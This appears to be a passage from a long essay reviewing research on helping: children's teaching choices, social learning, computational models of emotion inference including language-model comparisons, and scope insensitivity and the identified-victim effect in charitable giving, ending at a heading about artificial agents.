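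Half of the children heard that Elmo, a puppet, wanted to see the lights, and the near mat was enough to show him. The other half heard that he wanted to learn how the toy worked, which required using the far mat to show that it made no difference. Children used the far mat 4.9 times on average when Elmo wanted to learn how the toy worked, and 1.4 times when he wanted to see the lights. Thirteen of the 24 children who heard that he wanted to learn how the toy worked showed him enough to work out what controlled the colours, compared with four of the 24 in the other group.

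This shows that children work harder when the learner needs more, but it may not show that they choose exactly what the learner needs. Eleven of the 24 children who had to explain the toy had answered a question about it wrongly, yet they went back and forth between the mats about as often as the rest. They may have been showing Elmo everything they could think of. Gweon and colleagues reply that the children could have done many irrelevant things, such as stacking the blocks, and that even their first four actions were more informative than the other group's.

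A long lesson also takes up the learner's time, so the right amount of help depends on what the learner already knows. In Gweon, Shafto and Schulz's *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching* (2018), children aged five to seven preferred a teacher who gave an exhaustive demonstration when the learner knew nothing about the toy. An earlier version of that research, *Children consider prior knowledge and the cost of information*, reports that children also take account of a learner's knowledge when they teach.

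### When help does harm

Two of the older children in the toy study did the opposite of what the model predicts, leaving the harder toy for the learner to explore. They said they wanted to give the learner the chance to work out something challenging. Two children are too few to establish a pattern, but their reason is a good one, and the model leaves it out by counting the 6 units it takes to discover toy A purely as a loss. If the learner would get more than 5 units of satisfaction or practice from the search, the better choice is to teach toy B. Gweon told Stanford News that researchers can't yet fully explain when people see the effort of learning as a negative and when as a positive.

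The benefit of practice may only appear later. If working out toy A would make each of the next three toys 3 units easier, teaching it saves the learner 6 units of effort today but adds 9 over the following week. A parent who always does up a child's coat makes the same trade-off every morning, and helping looks worthwhile each time because the child is slow and the bus is coming. If a model evaluates each morning separately, helping will always come out as the better choice, because the model leaves out the later benefit of practice.

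Children seem to recognise that finding something out can leave a person better prepared than being told. In *Children seek help based on how others learn*, Bridgers, De Simone and colleagues (2023) tested 536 German children aged three to eight. When the children needed help with a problem, they turned to someone who had solved an earlier problem independently. They may have thought that the discovery had taught that person something useful, or that only a clever person would have made it. In the second case, their choice would not be evidence that leaving learners alone benefits them.

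Instruction can also narrow what a learner looks for. If a knowledgeable adult demonstrates one thing that a toy does, a child who trusts the adult to be thorough can reasonably conclude that it does nothing else of interest. In Gweon, Pelton and colleagues' *Sins of omission* (2014), children explored a new toy more widely when its demonstrator had previously left out some of what another toy could do. The form of the lesson may matter too. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025) compared demonstrations with lessons in which an adult encouraged preschoolers to explore, and concluded that teaching and exploration can go together. A teacher could therefore save a learner trouble without discouraging exploration by showing one function and mentioning that there are others.

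Some people would rather be left alone. The model has no term for this, and adding one makes the decision depend on how sure the helper is that the learner wants help. Say a lesson is worth 5 units to a learner who wants it and −4 to one who doesn't, because it annoys them. It is worth offering only if the chance that the learner wants it is above 4/9, or about 44%. A helper can judge this chance better by asking first or by waiting to see whether the learner is stuck or just busy.

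Waiting helps only if the helper pays attention to the learner. According to *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023), three-year-olds tend to assume that another child has learned what they taught. Four- and five-year-olds look at how well the other child plays and can infer from mistakes what that child knows. A three-year-old may therefore stop teaching too soon, while an older child is better able to notice when a second lesson would be unwelcome.

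### The learner's choice

Instead of waiting for a teacher, learners can watch someone who knows what to do or try for themselves. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, studied this choice in a treasure hunt. The player had to reach a chest, sometimes behind a coloured barrier that opened only with an amulet of the same colour. Several wizards stood on the map, but only one wizard of each colour had an amulet. A computer-controlled expert knew which wizards had them, but might be heading for a different chest. On every turn, the player could either move or watch the expert take one step.

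The model compares the cost of searching straight away with

expected cost of watching = sum over possibilities of P(possibility) × (cost of watching + cost of the search that remains)

The player infers the expert's possible goals and beliefs by inverse planning. For example, suppose a player who searches now expects to spend 12 points, and each step of watching the expert uses 1 point. There is a 70% chance that the expert needs the same amulet, in which case three steps of watching will reveal the right wizard and the player will then spend 6 more points, for a total of 9. Otherwise, two steps will show that the expert is going elsewhere, and the player will still have to spend 12, for a total of 14. Watching is expected to use 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 14 = 10.5 points, so the player should watch. If the wizards were close enough for a search to use only 9 points, watching would use 0.7 × 9 + 0.3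 × 11 = 9.6, so the player should search immediately.

Across four experiments, the model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at 0.90 to 0.95. Models with one part missing did much worse. In the first experiment, which had one expert and one chest, a model that included downsides but left out reasoning about the expert's mind correlated at 0.66. A model that included this reasoning but left out the downsides of watching correlated at only 0.06, because it predicted that players would keep watching even when the wizards were right beside them.

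An earlier version, Ying, Truong and colleagues' *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), shows how closely people matched their watching time to what they needed. The experimenters recruited 222 American adults and excluded 16 whose final scores were below zero. On one map, players watched the expert for 2.9 steps on average, but for 7 when the experimenters added two more wizards, which made the expert's early moves less informative. On another map, they stopped watching after about four steps, once they could see that the expert was heading for a chest irrelevant to their own search.

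These adults explored alone when exploring used few points, and a five-year-old teacher tends to leave the easy toy for the learner to discover. Teacher and learner therefore make much the same calculation, one to decide what to teach and the other to decide whether to explore alone. The game can't show whether people also value discovery for its own sake, because it rewarded players for saving points and they learned nothing about the next map from finding one wizard. On average, players in the 2025 study watched slightly longer than was optimal under the model. Ying and colleagues suggest that they did so in case the expert's last move was a mistake.

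The expert in the game never offered a lesson, but players learned from it when that was useful and otherwise ignored it. Similarly, a person who can't tell whether help is welcome can do the task where the learner can see it. The learner then decides whether to watch, and knows better than the helper how useful watching would be. This works less well for a toddler who doesn't yet know what to look for, or when the important step is hidden, for example if someone opened the flap of the spoon box on the side facing away from the child.

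## Working out what another person feels

Someone who is stuck on a task may be enjoying the challenge or close to tears, and each calls for a different kind of help. Psychologists call reasoning about other people's emotions affective cognition, and their models usually describe it as a chain. An event happens, the person evaluates it against what they wanted and expected (an appraisal), the appraisal leads to an emotion, and the emotion shows in their face, words or actions. An observer who knows the event and the person's wants can follow the chain forwards to predict an emotion. An observer who knows only the emotion can use Bayes' rule to work back to the event:

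P(event | emotion) ∝ P(emotion | event) × P(event)

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, give the example of finding a friend in tears. Failing an exam would upset her, so the probability of tears given a failed exam is high. But she no longer takes classes, so the probability that she failed an exam is close to zero, and something else must have happened.

### The same win on two wheels

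Ong and colleagues tested this account with a gambling game, in which it is safe to assume that everyone wants more money. In the first of four experiments, 100 people watched stick figures spin wheels with three possible prizes and rated how strongly each player would feel eight emotions, on scales from 1 to 9. Three features of the result predicted most of the emotions: the amount won, the prediction error (the amount won minus the wheel's average prize) and the size of that error, whatever its direction. For happiness, the fitted formula was

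happiness = 4.515 + 0.0386 × amount won + 0.0350 × prediction error − 0.0177 × size of error

Suppose a player wins $60 on a wheel with equal sectors of $25, $60 and $100. The average prize is $61.67, so the player wins $1.67 less than expected, and the formula gives a happiness of 6.74. On a wheel with equal sectors of $10, $20 and $60, the average prize is $30. The same $60 is now $30 more than expected, and happiness rises to 7.35. The last term in the formula makes disappointments affect happiness more than pleasant surprises do. For a given amount won, each dollar below expectation lowers happiness by about 0.053 points, while each dollar above it adds 0.017.

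Ong and colleagues also tried other features, such as the gap between the amount won and the largest prize, and whether the wheel stopped close to a different prize. None of these improved predictions for most of the emotions. When they pooled data from 690 people in three of the experiments, near misses did have a small effect on predicted happiness. If the wheel stopped on $60 just short of the $100 sector, predicted happiness fell about as much as if the person had won $2 less.

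In the second experiment, a square hid the result. Another 122 people saw the player's emotions as positions on sliders and judged how likely each prize was. For the wheel with $25, $60 and $100, the formula predicts a happiness of 3.5, 6.7 or 9.0. If the happiness slider shows 7, and ratings vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 2 points, Bayes' rule gives the three prizes probabilities of 12%, 55% and 33%. The full model used all eight emotions at once, and its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.81. That is close to the practical limit, since two halves of the human data correlated at 0.90. However, the experimenters had generated the slider positions from the first group's ratings, not from the players' real feelings. The result therefore shows only that people's reasoning from prizes to emotions is consistent with their reasoning from emotions to prizes.

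An observer often has two clues, such as the result and the player's face. Ong and colleagues combined them with the rule

P(emotion | result, face) ∝ P(emotion | result) × P(emotion | face) / P(emotion)

The division is needed because each of the first two terms already reflects how common the emotion is, so multiplying them counts that twice. A clue that fits many emotions about equally well changes the answer very little, so the clearer clue has more influence. An experiment with 465 people paired results and faces at random. The rule's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for predictions from the face alone and 0.69 for predictions from the result alone.

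With spoken reactions in place of faces, the correlation was 0.73. The rule assumes that a clue means the same thing whatever the result, but a word's meaning can change with the result. Observers who heard only "dang" rated the player's happiness at 2.66 on average. After one good result, the rating was 8.18 without a spoken reaction and 8.75 when the player also said "dang", presumably because people took the word as a sign of delight.

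### Split or steal

Gamblers at a wheel make no choices that reveal their motives, so Ong and colleagues' model predicts the same feelings for everyone with the same result. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) used a game from the British television show *Golden Balls* in which motives matter. Two players talk, then secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

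The first of their model's three steps uses inverse planning to infer what a player wanted and expected when choosing to split or steal. Players can care about money, about not getting less than the other player, and about not getting more. They can also care about what the audience will think of them in each of these respects. The model has no separate altruistic weight, w, so it represents concern for the other player as a dislike of getting more than them.

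The second step computes the appraisals. Suppose Arthur splits a pot of $100,000 because he thinks there is an 80% chance that Bella will split too, but she steals it. He expected $40,000 and got nothing, so his prediction error is −$40,000. If Bella had split, he would have had $50,000. If he had stolen too, neither would have anything, so he will regret his choice mainly if he minds having less than Bella. The model adjusts these amounts for how much Arthur cares about each thing and puts them on a logarithmic scale. The third step converts 19 such appraisals into 20 emotions, using weights learned from the predictions of 554 people.

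The main test used predictions from another 1,512 people about 20 invented players, each shown with a photograph and a short description. One player, for example, was described as a software engineer at Google. Houlihan and colleagues compared the full model with one that didn't use a player's choice to infer their motives, and with one based only on money. They measured fit by concordance, which is like a correlation but also falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low.

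| Model | Fit to all predictions | Fit to how each player differed from a generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The last column is the harder test, because any reasonable model can predict that winners will be happier than losers. Observers thought that the software engineer minded being behind more than did a city councillor who had also chosen to split, so they expected the engineer to feel more envy if the other player stole. Only the full model captured such differences to any useful degree. But Houlihan and colleagues gave it other people's ratings of each player's motives, so it doesn't explain how observers infer motives from a photograph and a job title.

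The money-only version left out social motives, but it also left out every comparison with what might have happened, so its poor fit isn't entirely due to the missing motives. The predictions of joy are better evidence for social motives. When the pot was the same size, observers expected a player who split it and took half to feel about as much joy as one who stole and took it all.

A helper also has to predict how someone would feel if they received help. In *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018) identified this kind of hypothetical reasoning as a gap for future models to fill. Houlihan and colleagues' model can predict reactions to outcomes that haven't happened, but only in one game with four possible outcomes.

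### Whether observers are right

Neither set of experiments tested whether observers were right about how the players felt. Ong and colleagues used stick figures as players. Houlihan and colleagues made up the games their observers judged, and they say they aimed to model people's intuitive theory of emotion, not to test its accuracy.

An observer who relied on a gambler's face after a near miss could easily misjudge how the gambler felt. In *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses*, people who played a wheel game themselves felt less lucky after narrowly missing a jackpot and luckier after narrowly avoiding a big penalty. Wu, van Dijk and Clark (2014), in *Near-wins and near-losses in gambling*, also found that near-wins made players feel less lucky, but facial recordings showed more activity in the muscle used for smiling. Losses increased activity in that muscle too, so it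 isn't a simple sign of pleasure.

The most direct way to check a guess about someone's feelings is to ask that person. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of real emotional events, along with the writers' own appraisals and emotions. For 500 of the accounts, five strangers read the story and answered the same questions from the writer's point of view. The strangers got the broad pattern right and named much the same common emotions. But they tended to overestimate how urgent the event had felt, and they rated negative feelings as slightly weaker than the writers did. They also saw fewer emotions at once. Writers who reported any positive emotions named 4.1 on average, while strangers who saw any named 3.4.

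In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared readers' emotion labels for pieces of writing with the writers' own. Readers often missed what the writer felt, but they did better when they were demographically similar to the writer, which suggests that they relied partly on how they would have felt themselves.

Whether the other person feels understood may matter most for a helper. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared support seekers' own ratings of this and five related feelings with outsiders' ratings. Median agreement with the support seekers was 0.33 for online workers and 0.11 for trained experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The support seekers mostly gave ratings of 5, 6 or 7, and a narrow range tends to lower this kind of score. The experts may also have judged how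 good the support was rather than how it felt to receive it.

Self-reports can be wrong too. Ong and colleagues suggest that people may work out their own emotions with the same kind of theory that they apply to others. Even so, appraisals clearly help predict what people say they feel. Houlihan and colleagues cite a program that used ratings of 25 appraisals to choose among 14 emotions. Its choices matched people's reports for 51% of 6,000 real events, whereas random guessing would match about 7%.

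### How language models compare

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic comparison of people and large language models. In one of its stories, Amy applies to two colleges and gets into one of them. Each question leaves out one part of the story, such as which college she wanted, whether she thought she could influence the decision, or how she feels, and the reader has to infer it. The experimenters put 1,280 such questions to 567 people and to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, which are now well out of date.

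Each answer was scored by whether it matched the majority of human answers. On emotions, Claude matched the majority 62% of the time, compared with 64% for the average person. It did better than people at inferring whether a character felt in control (87% against 73%) and worse at inferring whether the character felt safe (61% against 70%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with the majority by about 7 percentage points.

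A model that beats the average person on this measure is better at picking the popular answer, which may not be how someone in Amy's position would feel. Popular answers can also differ from what appraisal theory predicts. In the stories about safety and expectation, participants chose the emotion that the experimenters had assigned from theory only 41% of the time, but they agreed with one another 69% of the time.

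The choice of standard also affects how to interpret the results of *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025). *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* tested language models on stories about a prisoner's dilemma, using appraisal theory and earlier findings to determine the correct answers. It reports that the models linked anger to unfairness whatever the context. That link could be a crude shortcut, but ordinary observers might make it too.

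Self-reports are a better standard for judging whether a model understands a particular person. Li and colleagues found that language models matched writers' own labels better than human readers did on nearly every measure, although the models also fell well short. Sun and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that the stronger ones equalled or beat human observers on some tasks but fell short at recognising positive emotions and explaining the writer's appraisals. The result for explanations is less convincing because the scoring measured how closely a model's text resembled the writer's, so a correct explanation in different words could score badly.

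Sun and colleagues also gave the models a written explanation of how the writer had seen the event, then replaced it with an observer's opposing explanation. A model that reasons from appraisals should change its predicted emotion to match. Some models that predicted emotions well were not especially sensitive to this change, so they may have been linking events directly to the emotions that usually follow. Such a model would do badly with someone who is relieved to lose a job, even though it would do well with most people who lose one.

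### Accuracy without concern

Models of affective cognition describe what an observer believes about another person's feelings, and they leave out whether the observer cares. In the basic formula for helping, those beliefs affect the estimate of the other person's reward but not w, the weight the observer gives to that reward.

When a friend comes home silent after an interview, you may not know whether they are upset and want company or are only tired, much as the passer-by was unsure whether help was welcome. If their expression shows that they are upset, even a modest w may be enough to make you stay. With w = 0, reading the expression correctly gives you no reason to stay. Someone with a negative w could use the same knowledge to choose the most hurtful remark. Gandhi and colleagues warn that people could use models that understand emotions to manipulate or deceive.

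Psychologists make a similar distinction between cognitive empathy, which is understanding what others think and feel, and affective empathy, which is sharing their feelings. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave language models standard tests of both. Large models did better than people, including psychology students, on cognitive empathy, but scored significantly lower than people on affective empathy. The second result is hard to interpret, since a model's answers about sharing feelings may only reflect how its developers trained it to describe itself. A person can also share someone's distress without wanting to help, and may walk away because the distress is painful.

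Sounding caring doesn't show that someone cares. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Replies from three language models received average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20, while replies from people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71. These ratings measure how empathic a reply seems to a reader. The naive utility calculus implies that kind words are weak evidence of concern when they take almost no effort, whether a person or a model writes them.

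People can also care without being good at showing it. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support to a language model that described realistic troubles. Participants reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it, and personalised coaching made them significantly better at expressing it. The success of the coaching suggests that many of them lacked skill more than concern, though they may have exaggerated what they felt, particularly towards a program.

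None of these studies measured both accuracy and w in the same people. Researchers could do so by comparing participants' guesses about someone's feelings with that person's own report, then measuring how much money or effort the participants would give up for the same person. Participants could score high on either measure and low on the other. A skilled con artist, for example, would guess feelings accurately but give up little.

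## How giving responds to the number of people in need

Most of the helpers in these models face one person, or a few whom they can tell apart. A famine or an epidemic affects thousands at once. If a helper gave each of those people the same altruistic weight, w, the basic formula would become

U = w × N × reward per person − cost

where N is the number of people the help reaches. Someone who would pay up to $5 to spare one stranger an illness should then pay up to $5,000 to spare a thousand strangers the same illness, if they can afford it. In many studies, the sums people offer rise far less than this or not at all, which psychologists and economists call scope insensitivity.

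N is the number of people helped, which may differ from the number in need. A $5 gift buys about as much food in a famine that affects three million children as in one that affects three hundred, so the size of the famine is not in itself a reason to give more. But a payment that would save everyone achieves more when there are more people to save.

### Paying to save birds

In the best-known survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Each person was asked about only one number of birds. The answers averaged $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

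The survey is weak evidence about giving because nobody had to pay. Someone may say "$80" to express approval of protecting birds, without considering what they would have to give up. Another reason for caution is that the oil company Exxon commissioned the survey after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, in anticipation of litigation. Exxon stood to gain from evidence that such surveys are a poor way to value damage to nature.

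Other surveys have found similar results. In four western American states, researchers asked residents what they would pay to preserve wilderness. Offers for the full set of 57 areas were just 28% higher than offers for a single area. But the literature is much larger than its most quoted examples. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to critics of the method, counts more than 30 tests of scope insensitivity that used independent samples. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes in Arctic Norway. Their main analysis did not clearly show whether the size of the spill affected the amount.

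### One named child

In the first study in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), 121 people on a university campus in Pennsylvania each earned $5 for an unrelated questionnaire, then read a letter inviting them to donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. One version of the letter showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave statistics, for example that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading the letter about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

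People gave more in response to a letter about a child named Rokia than to one about millions of people in need. This is an example of the identified-victim effect, a greater willingness to help a particular person than people known only as a number. If donors had given everyone's welfare equal weight, the two letters should have drawn similar gifts, because a few dollars buy about as much food in either case. But the letters differed in more than whether they named someone. Rokia's letter also had a picture, described one child instead of millions, and promised that the money would change her life.

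Later analyses have found an effect close to zero. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley in 2016 combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping. Gifts in the Rokia study had a standard deviation of roughly $2, so a correlation of 0.05 would amount to about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 that Small and colleagues found. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same results, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and estimated a correlation of 0.002, which would amount to less than a cent.

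*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this correction method pulls real effects towards zero, so an estimate near zero isn't enough to show that there is no effect. However, Maier and colleagues also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment, and identification explained essentially none of the variation in giving (a 95% interval of 0 to 0.3%). The entry for *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

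More recent work has mostly agreed. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports a series of experiments in which a child's picture or story generally made no difference to how much people were willing to donate. In one experiment, a personal letter from a child's parents did worse than a description of a hospital's work. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which René Bekkers and colleagues reviewed replications across research on giving. The identified-victim effect had failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

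The average effect is therefore very small and may be zero, though it could be larger in special cases. Lee and Feeley found it most reliable when appeals for money showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for their situation. Rokia's letter fits that description well, so the failure to replicate the Rokia study counts against this exception too.

Experiments have also given little support to the usual explanation, that people give more to a single identified person because they feel more for that person. In the original study, people gave more to Rokia, a single child, but did not report reliably stronger feelings about her. In the newer experiments, identifying the recipient made people feel more but did not generally make them give more.

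### From one victim to eight

Compassion fade is a decline in concern or help as the number of victims grows. It is a stronger claim than scope insensitivity, which requires only that help does not grow in proportion to that number. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, asked people to help pay for an expensive drug that would save either one sick child or eight. Some participants also saw names, ages and a picture, which increased contributions mainly when there was a single child.

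An independent replication with 1,835 Americans found no such pattern. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would donate. They offered about $3 on average, whether the drug would save one child or eight and whether or not they saw a picture. The children's nationality had a larger effect. Participants offered about a quarter of a standard deviation less to children described as Russian than to those described as American.

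The $5 limit may have partly hidden how giving responds to the number of people in need, since about 36% of the participants who read about American children offered the full amount. The donations were also hypothetical. Even so, the sample was large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the original one.

Other evidence on compassion fade is mixed. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that people helped less when there were more victims. But Bekkers and colleagues warn that meta-analyses based only on published studies probably overstate effects. One of the recent picture experiments did find compassion fade. By contrast, Meier's *Compassion for all* found that campaigns for larger groups on the fundraising website GoFundMe raised more money, after adjusting for each campaign's category and description. However, larger groups may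 also have more friends to spread the word, which could increase donations regardless of how donors value lives.

It is therefore doubtful that adding a second or an eighth victim usually reduces giving. There is better evidence that it often doesn't increase giving. Even that is far from what a model that weights each child equally would predict, because a dollar towards the drug does eight times as much good when the drug saves eight children instead of one.

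### Why the number might count for so little

Researchers have proposed several formulas for the value of helping N people. In the table, r is the reward to each person, and the last column compares saving eight similar children with saving one.

| Account | Value of helping N people | Eight children compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | w × N × r | 8 times |
| Concave value | w × N^0.3 × r | 1.9 times |
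| Averaging | w × average r | the same |
| One image | w × r of the person pictured | the same |
| Moral satisfaction | a fixed amount | the same |
| Perceived impact | w × r × share of those at risk who are saved | the same if all are saved |

On the concave account, each extra life adds less value than the one before. Small (2010) compares this to perception, where a change is harder to notice against a larger background. With an exponent of 0.3, a thousandfold rise in N multiplies value by 1000^0.3, or about 8. Someone who would pay $5 to help one person would pay about $40 to help a thousand, or 4 cents each. (The exponent applies to the number of people, unlike the one that Stanley and colleagues put on a single stranger's payoff.)

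Even this curve is too steep for the bird survey. It predicts that a hundredfold rise in the number of birds would multiply value by 4, taking the $80 to about $318, whereas the actual answers imply an exponent of about 0.02. The curve also never turns down, so it can't produce compassion fade.

Giving can fall as the number of people in need rises if donors average their responses to each person instead of adding them. Suppose one child's story moves a donor by 8 units and a second child's by 6. The sum is 14, but the average is 7, so a donor who averages cares less about the pair than about the first child alone. Averaging would also fit a result from Small and colleagues, in which people gave $2.38 when shown only the story of one child, Rokia, $1.14 when shown only statistics, and $1.43 when shown both. A concave value function, in which each additional person adds less value, can't explain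 why more information about need reduced the gift.

If people instead picture a single victim, such as one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, the number of victims won't affect how much they give. Attention to one payoff can sway a hurried choice in the dictator game, but here attention to one image would determine the whole value of helping. This would explain why people offered about the same amount however many birds were at risk. It also suggests that a better image should increase giving, but recent experiments with pictures mostly found that it didn't.

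A donor may also give to feel that they have done their part, and that feeling is much the same whether the gift saves 2,000 birds or 200,000. In the strict version of this explanation, people set aside a fixed sum for good causes, which *Altruism budgets or benevolence constraints?* (2026) calls an altruism budget. Researchers can test this by tracking the same person's gifts across causes. If the sum is fixed, a gift to one cause should reduce that person's total gifts to the others by the same amount.

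A fundraising technique called unit asking provides evidence against the idea that donors have a rigid budget for giving. The fundraiser first asks how much a donor would give to help one child, then how much they would give to help the whole group. Asking the first question increases the second answer, even though it doesn't change how much money the donor has. Bekkers and colleagues list this effect among the findings that have held up in replications. The first question may make the group's size harder to ignore, since offering $5 for one child and $5 for twenty looks odd when the two answers are side by side. Donors may also just treat the first figure as a minimum.

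According to the perceived-impact account, people give more when their gift would solve a larger share of a problem. Saving ten people out of 200 solves 5% of the problem, while saving ten out of ten million solves 0.0001%. This would also explain why people give more to help a named child, since she is a group of one and helping her solves the whole problem. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) examined four possible causes of this effect in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, and their data supported only perceived impact.

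In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested whether the share of people helped is all that matters by keeping it constant. They asked people to donate towards a house for a needy family, telling some that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would do so later. Nobody learned who the family was, yet people gave more when the charity had already chosen. Neither the number of people nor the share helped can explain that difference, but this experiment also needs to be repeated because the identified-victim effect has a weak record.

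None of these accounts explains all the results. Several of them explain equally well why people offer about the same amount however many need help, so another survey with two or three large numbers would do little to distinguish between them. A more useful experiment would vary the number saved and the number at risk independently, and include some victims with less moving stories.

### Comparing and deliberating

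According to *The Compassion Fade Effect* (Meier, 2025), laboratory studies suggest that donors give more to smaller groups when they see one appeal, but prefer larger groups when they compare several. People who see a single appeal have no other group size to compare it with. GoFundMe displays many campaigns together, which may be why larger groups did better there.

However, comparing a single person with a group doesn't always help the group. In another experiment by Kogut and Ritov, people who could give to a single child, a group or both gave similar amounts to the child and the group. They were less likely to give anything than people who saw only one of the two requests, and their average gift was smaller.

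Small and colleagues found a similar result when they taught people about the identified-victim effect before asking for money. The lesson cut the average gift to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36 but left gifts from people shown statistics almost unchanged, at $1.26. In a later study, some participants first did arithmetic problems, while others described their feelings about words such as "baby". The arithmetic group gave Rokia $1.19 and the feelings group gave her $2.34, while people shown statistics gave about $1.50 in both groups. In these experiments, then, deliberation made giving more consistent only by reducing gifts to Rokia. Maier and colleagues found no identified-victim effect, so this conclusion is now as uncertain as the effect itself.

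Deliberation can also have the opposite effect. Small and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and others in which people decided whether to subsidise treatment for patients with AIDS. Liberals gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness when a second task kept them from deliberating, but treated all patients alike when they had time to think. But in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025) say the evidence is still inconclusive on whether rational appeals influence moral behaviour.

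Telling people how effective a charity is seems to make little difference to their giving. Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026) combined 416 results from 124 papers. People's beliefs about a charity's effectiveness correlated with their giving at 0.42. When researchers varied what they told people about effectiveness, the correlation was only 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.17. People may decide that a charity is effective because they already like it. In two other experiments, participants who felt more empathy for a recipient also thought a donation would achieve more, even when encouraged to deliberate.

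People can rely on both feeling and calculation when they give. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* studied organ donors and effective altruists, who try to give where their money does the most good. In both groups, people with greater empathic ability gave more to effective causes.

### Whether it is a mistake

The argument for calling scope insensitivity an error is that the 200,000th bird to drown matters as much as the first. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* similarly argues that knowing some victims can't be helped is no reason to do less for those who can. But even if this pattern of giving is inconsistent, the data can't show which amount is wrong. Small and colleagues say that there is no correct value of a life, so people could be giving too much to one victim, too little to many, or both.

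A limited budget is the most obvious defence. Someone who values each bird at 4 cents but can spare only $80 would pay $80 for 2,000 birds and no more for 200,000. But the same person should offer only 80 cents for 20 birds. If people still offered $80, the budget couldn't be the reason. A limited budget is also a poor explanation of the results with sick children, since most people offered less than the full $5 and could have offered more to save eight.

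Donors may also doubt that a larger plan will work. If they think a plan to save 2,000 birds has a 90% chance of working and a plan to save 20,000 has a 9% chance, each would save 1,800 birds on average, so paying the same for both makes sense. In *scope insensitivity*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one commenter adds that a few surviving birds may breed until they fill the available habitat, so saving more birds now may not mean proportionally more birds later. These doubts are reasonable in particular cases, but to produce answers as close together as those in the survey, the chance of success would have to fall almost exactly as fast as the number of birds rises.

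Concern for reputation could make giving the same amount regardless of the number of birds saved sensible for the donor, though no better for the birds. If friends notice that someone gave $80 but not how many birds it saved, the gift earns the same credit whatever the number. However, this explanation requires reputation to be a strong motive for giving, and Bekkers and colleagues found that publicly recognising donors doesn't reliably increase gifts.

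Small and colleagues suggest that favouring identified victims may be a "second best". In 1987, the American public sent over $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well. The money could have saved more lives elsewhere, but without an identified victim many of the donors might have given nothing. This argument works only if identified victims bring in money that people would not otherwise give. If a name and a photograph add less than a cent to the average gift, a charity loses almost nothing in donations by describing the whole problem instead.

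## Should human helping be a target or a benchmark for artificial agents?

It is hard to say whether people are wrong to offer the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, so it is also hard to say whether a machine should copy them. The answer depends on how its designers use the data. They can use a model of human helping to predict what people will do, to set a machine's objective, or to test an existing machine.

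*General Social Agents* (2025) uses human choices for prediction, with choices from six dictator games serving as training data for simulated participants. In one game, the dictator can keep 600 and give 400, or keep 300 and give 700. A good simulation should choose selfishly about as often as people do. A developer who used the same choices as a target would build a machine as selfish as people are, which is much harder to defend. A developer who used them as a benchmark would only compare the machine with people, and a machine that chose differently might be doing worse than people or better.

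Accurate data are enough if the goal is to predict how people help. Using human helping as a target for artificial agents also requires an ethical argument, and using it as a benchmark requires some reason to think that the people in the data helped well.

### Who pays for a machine's help

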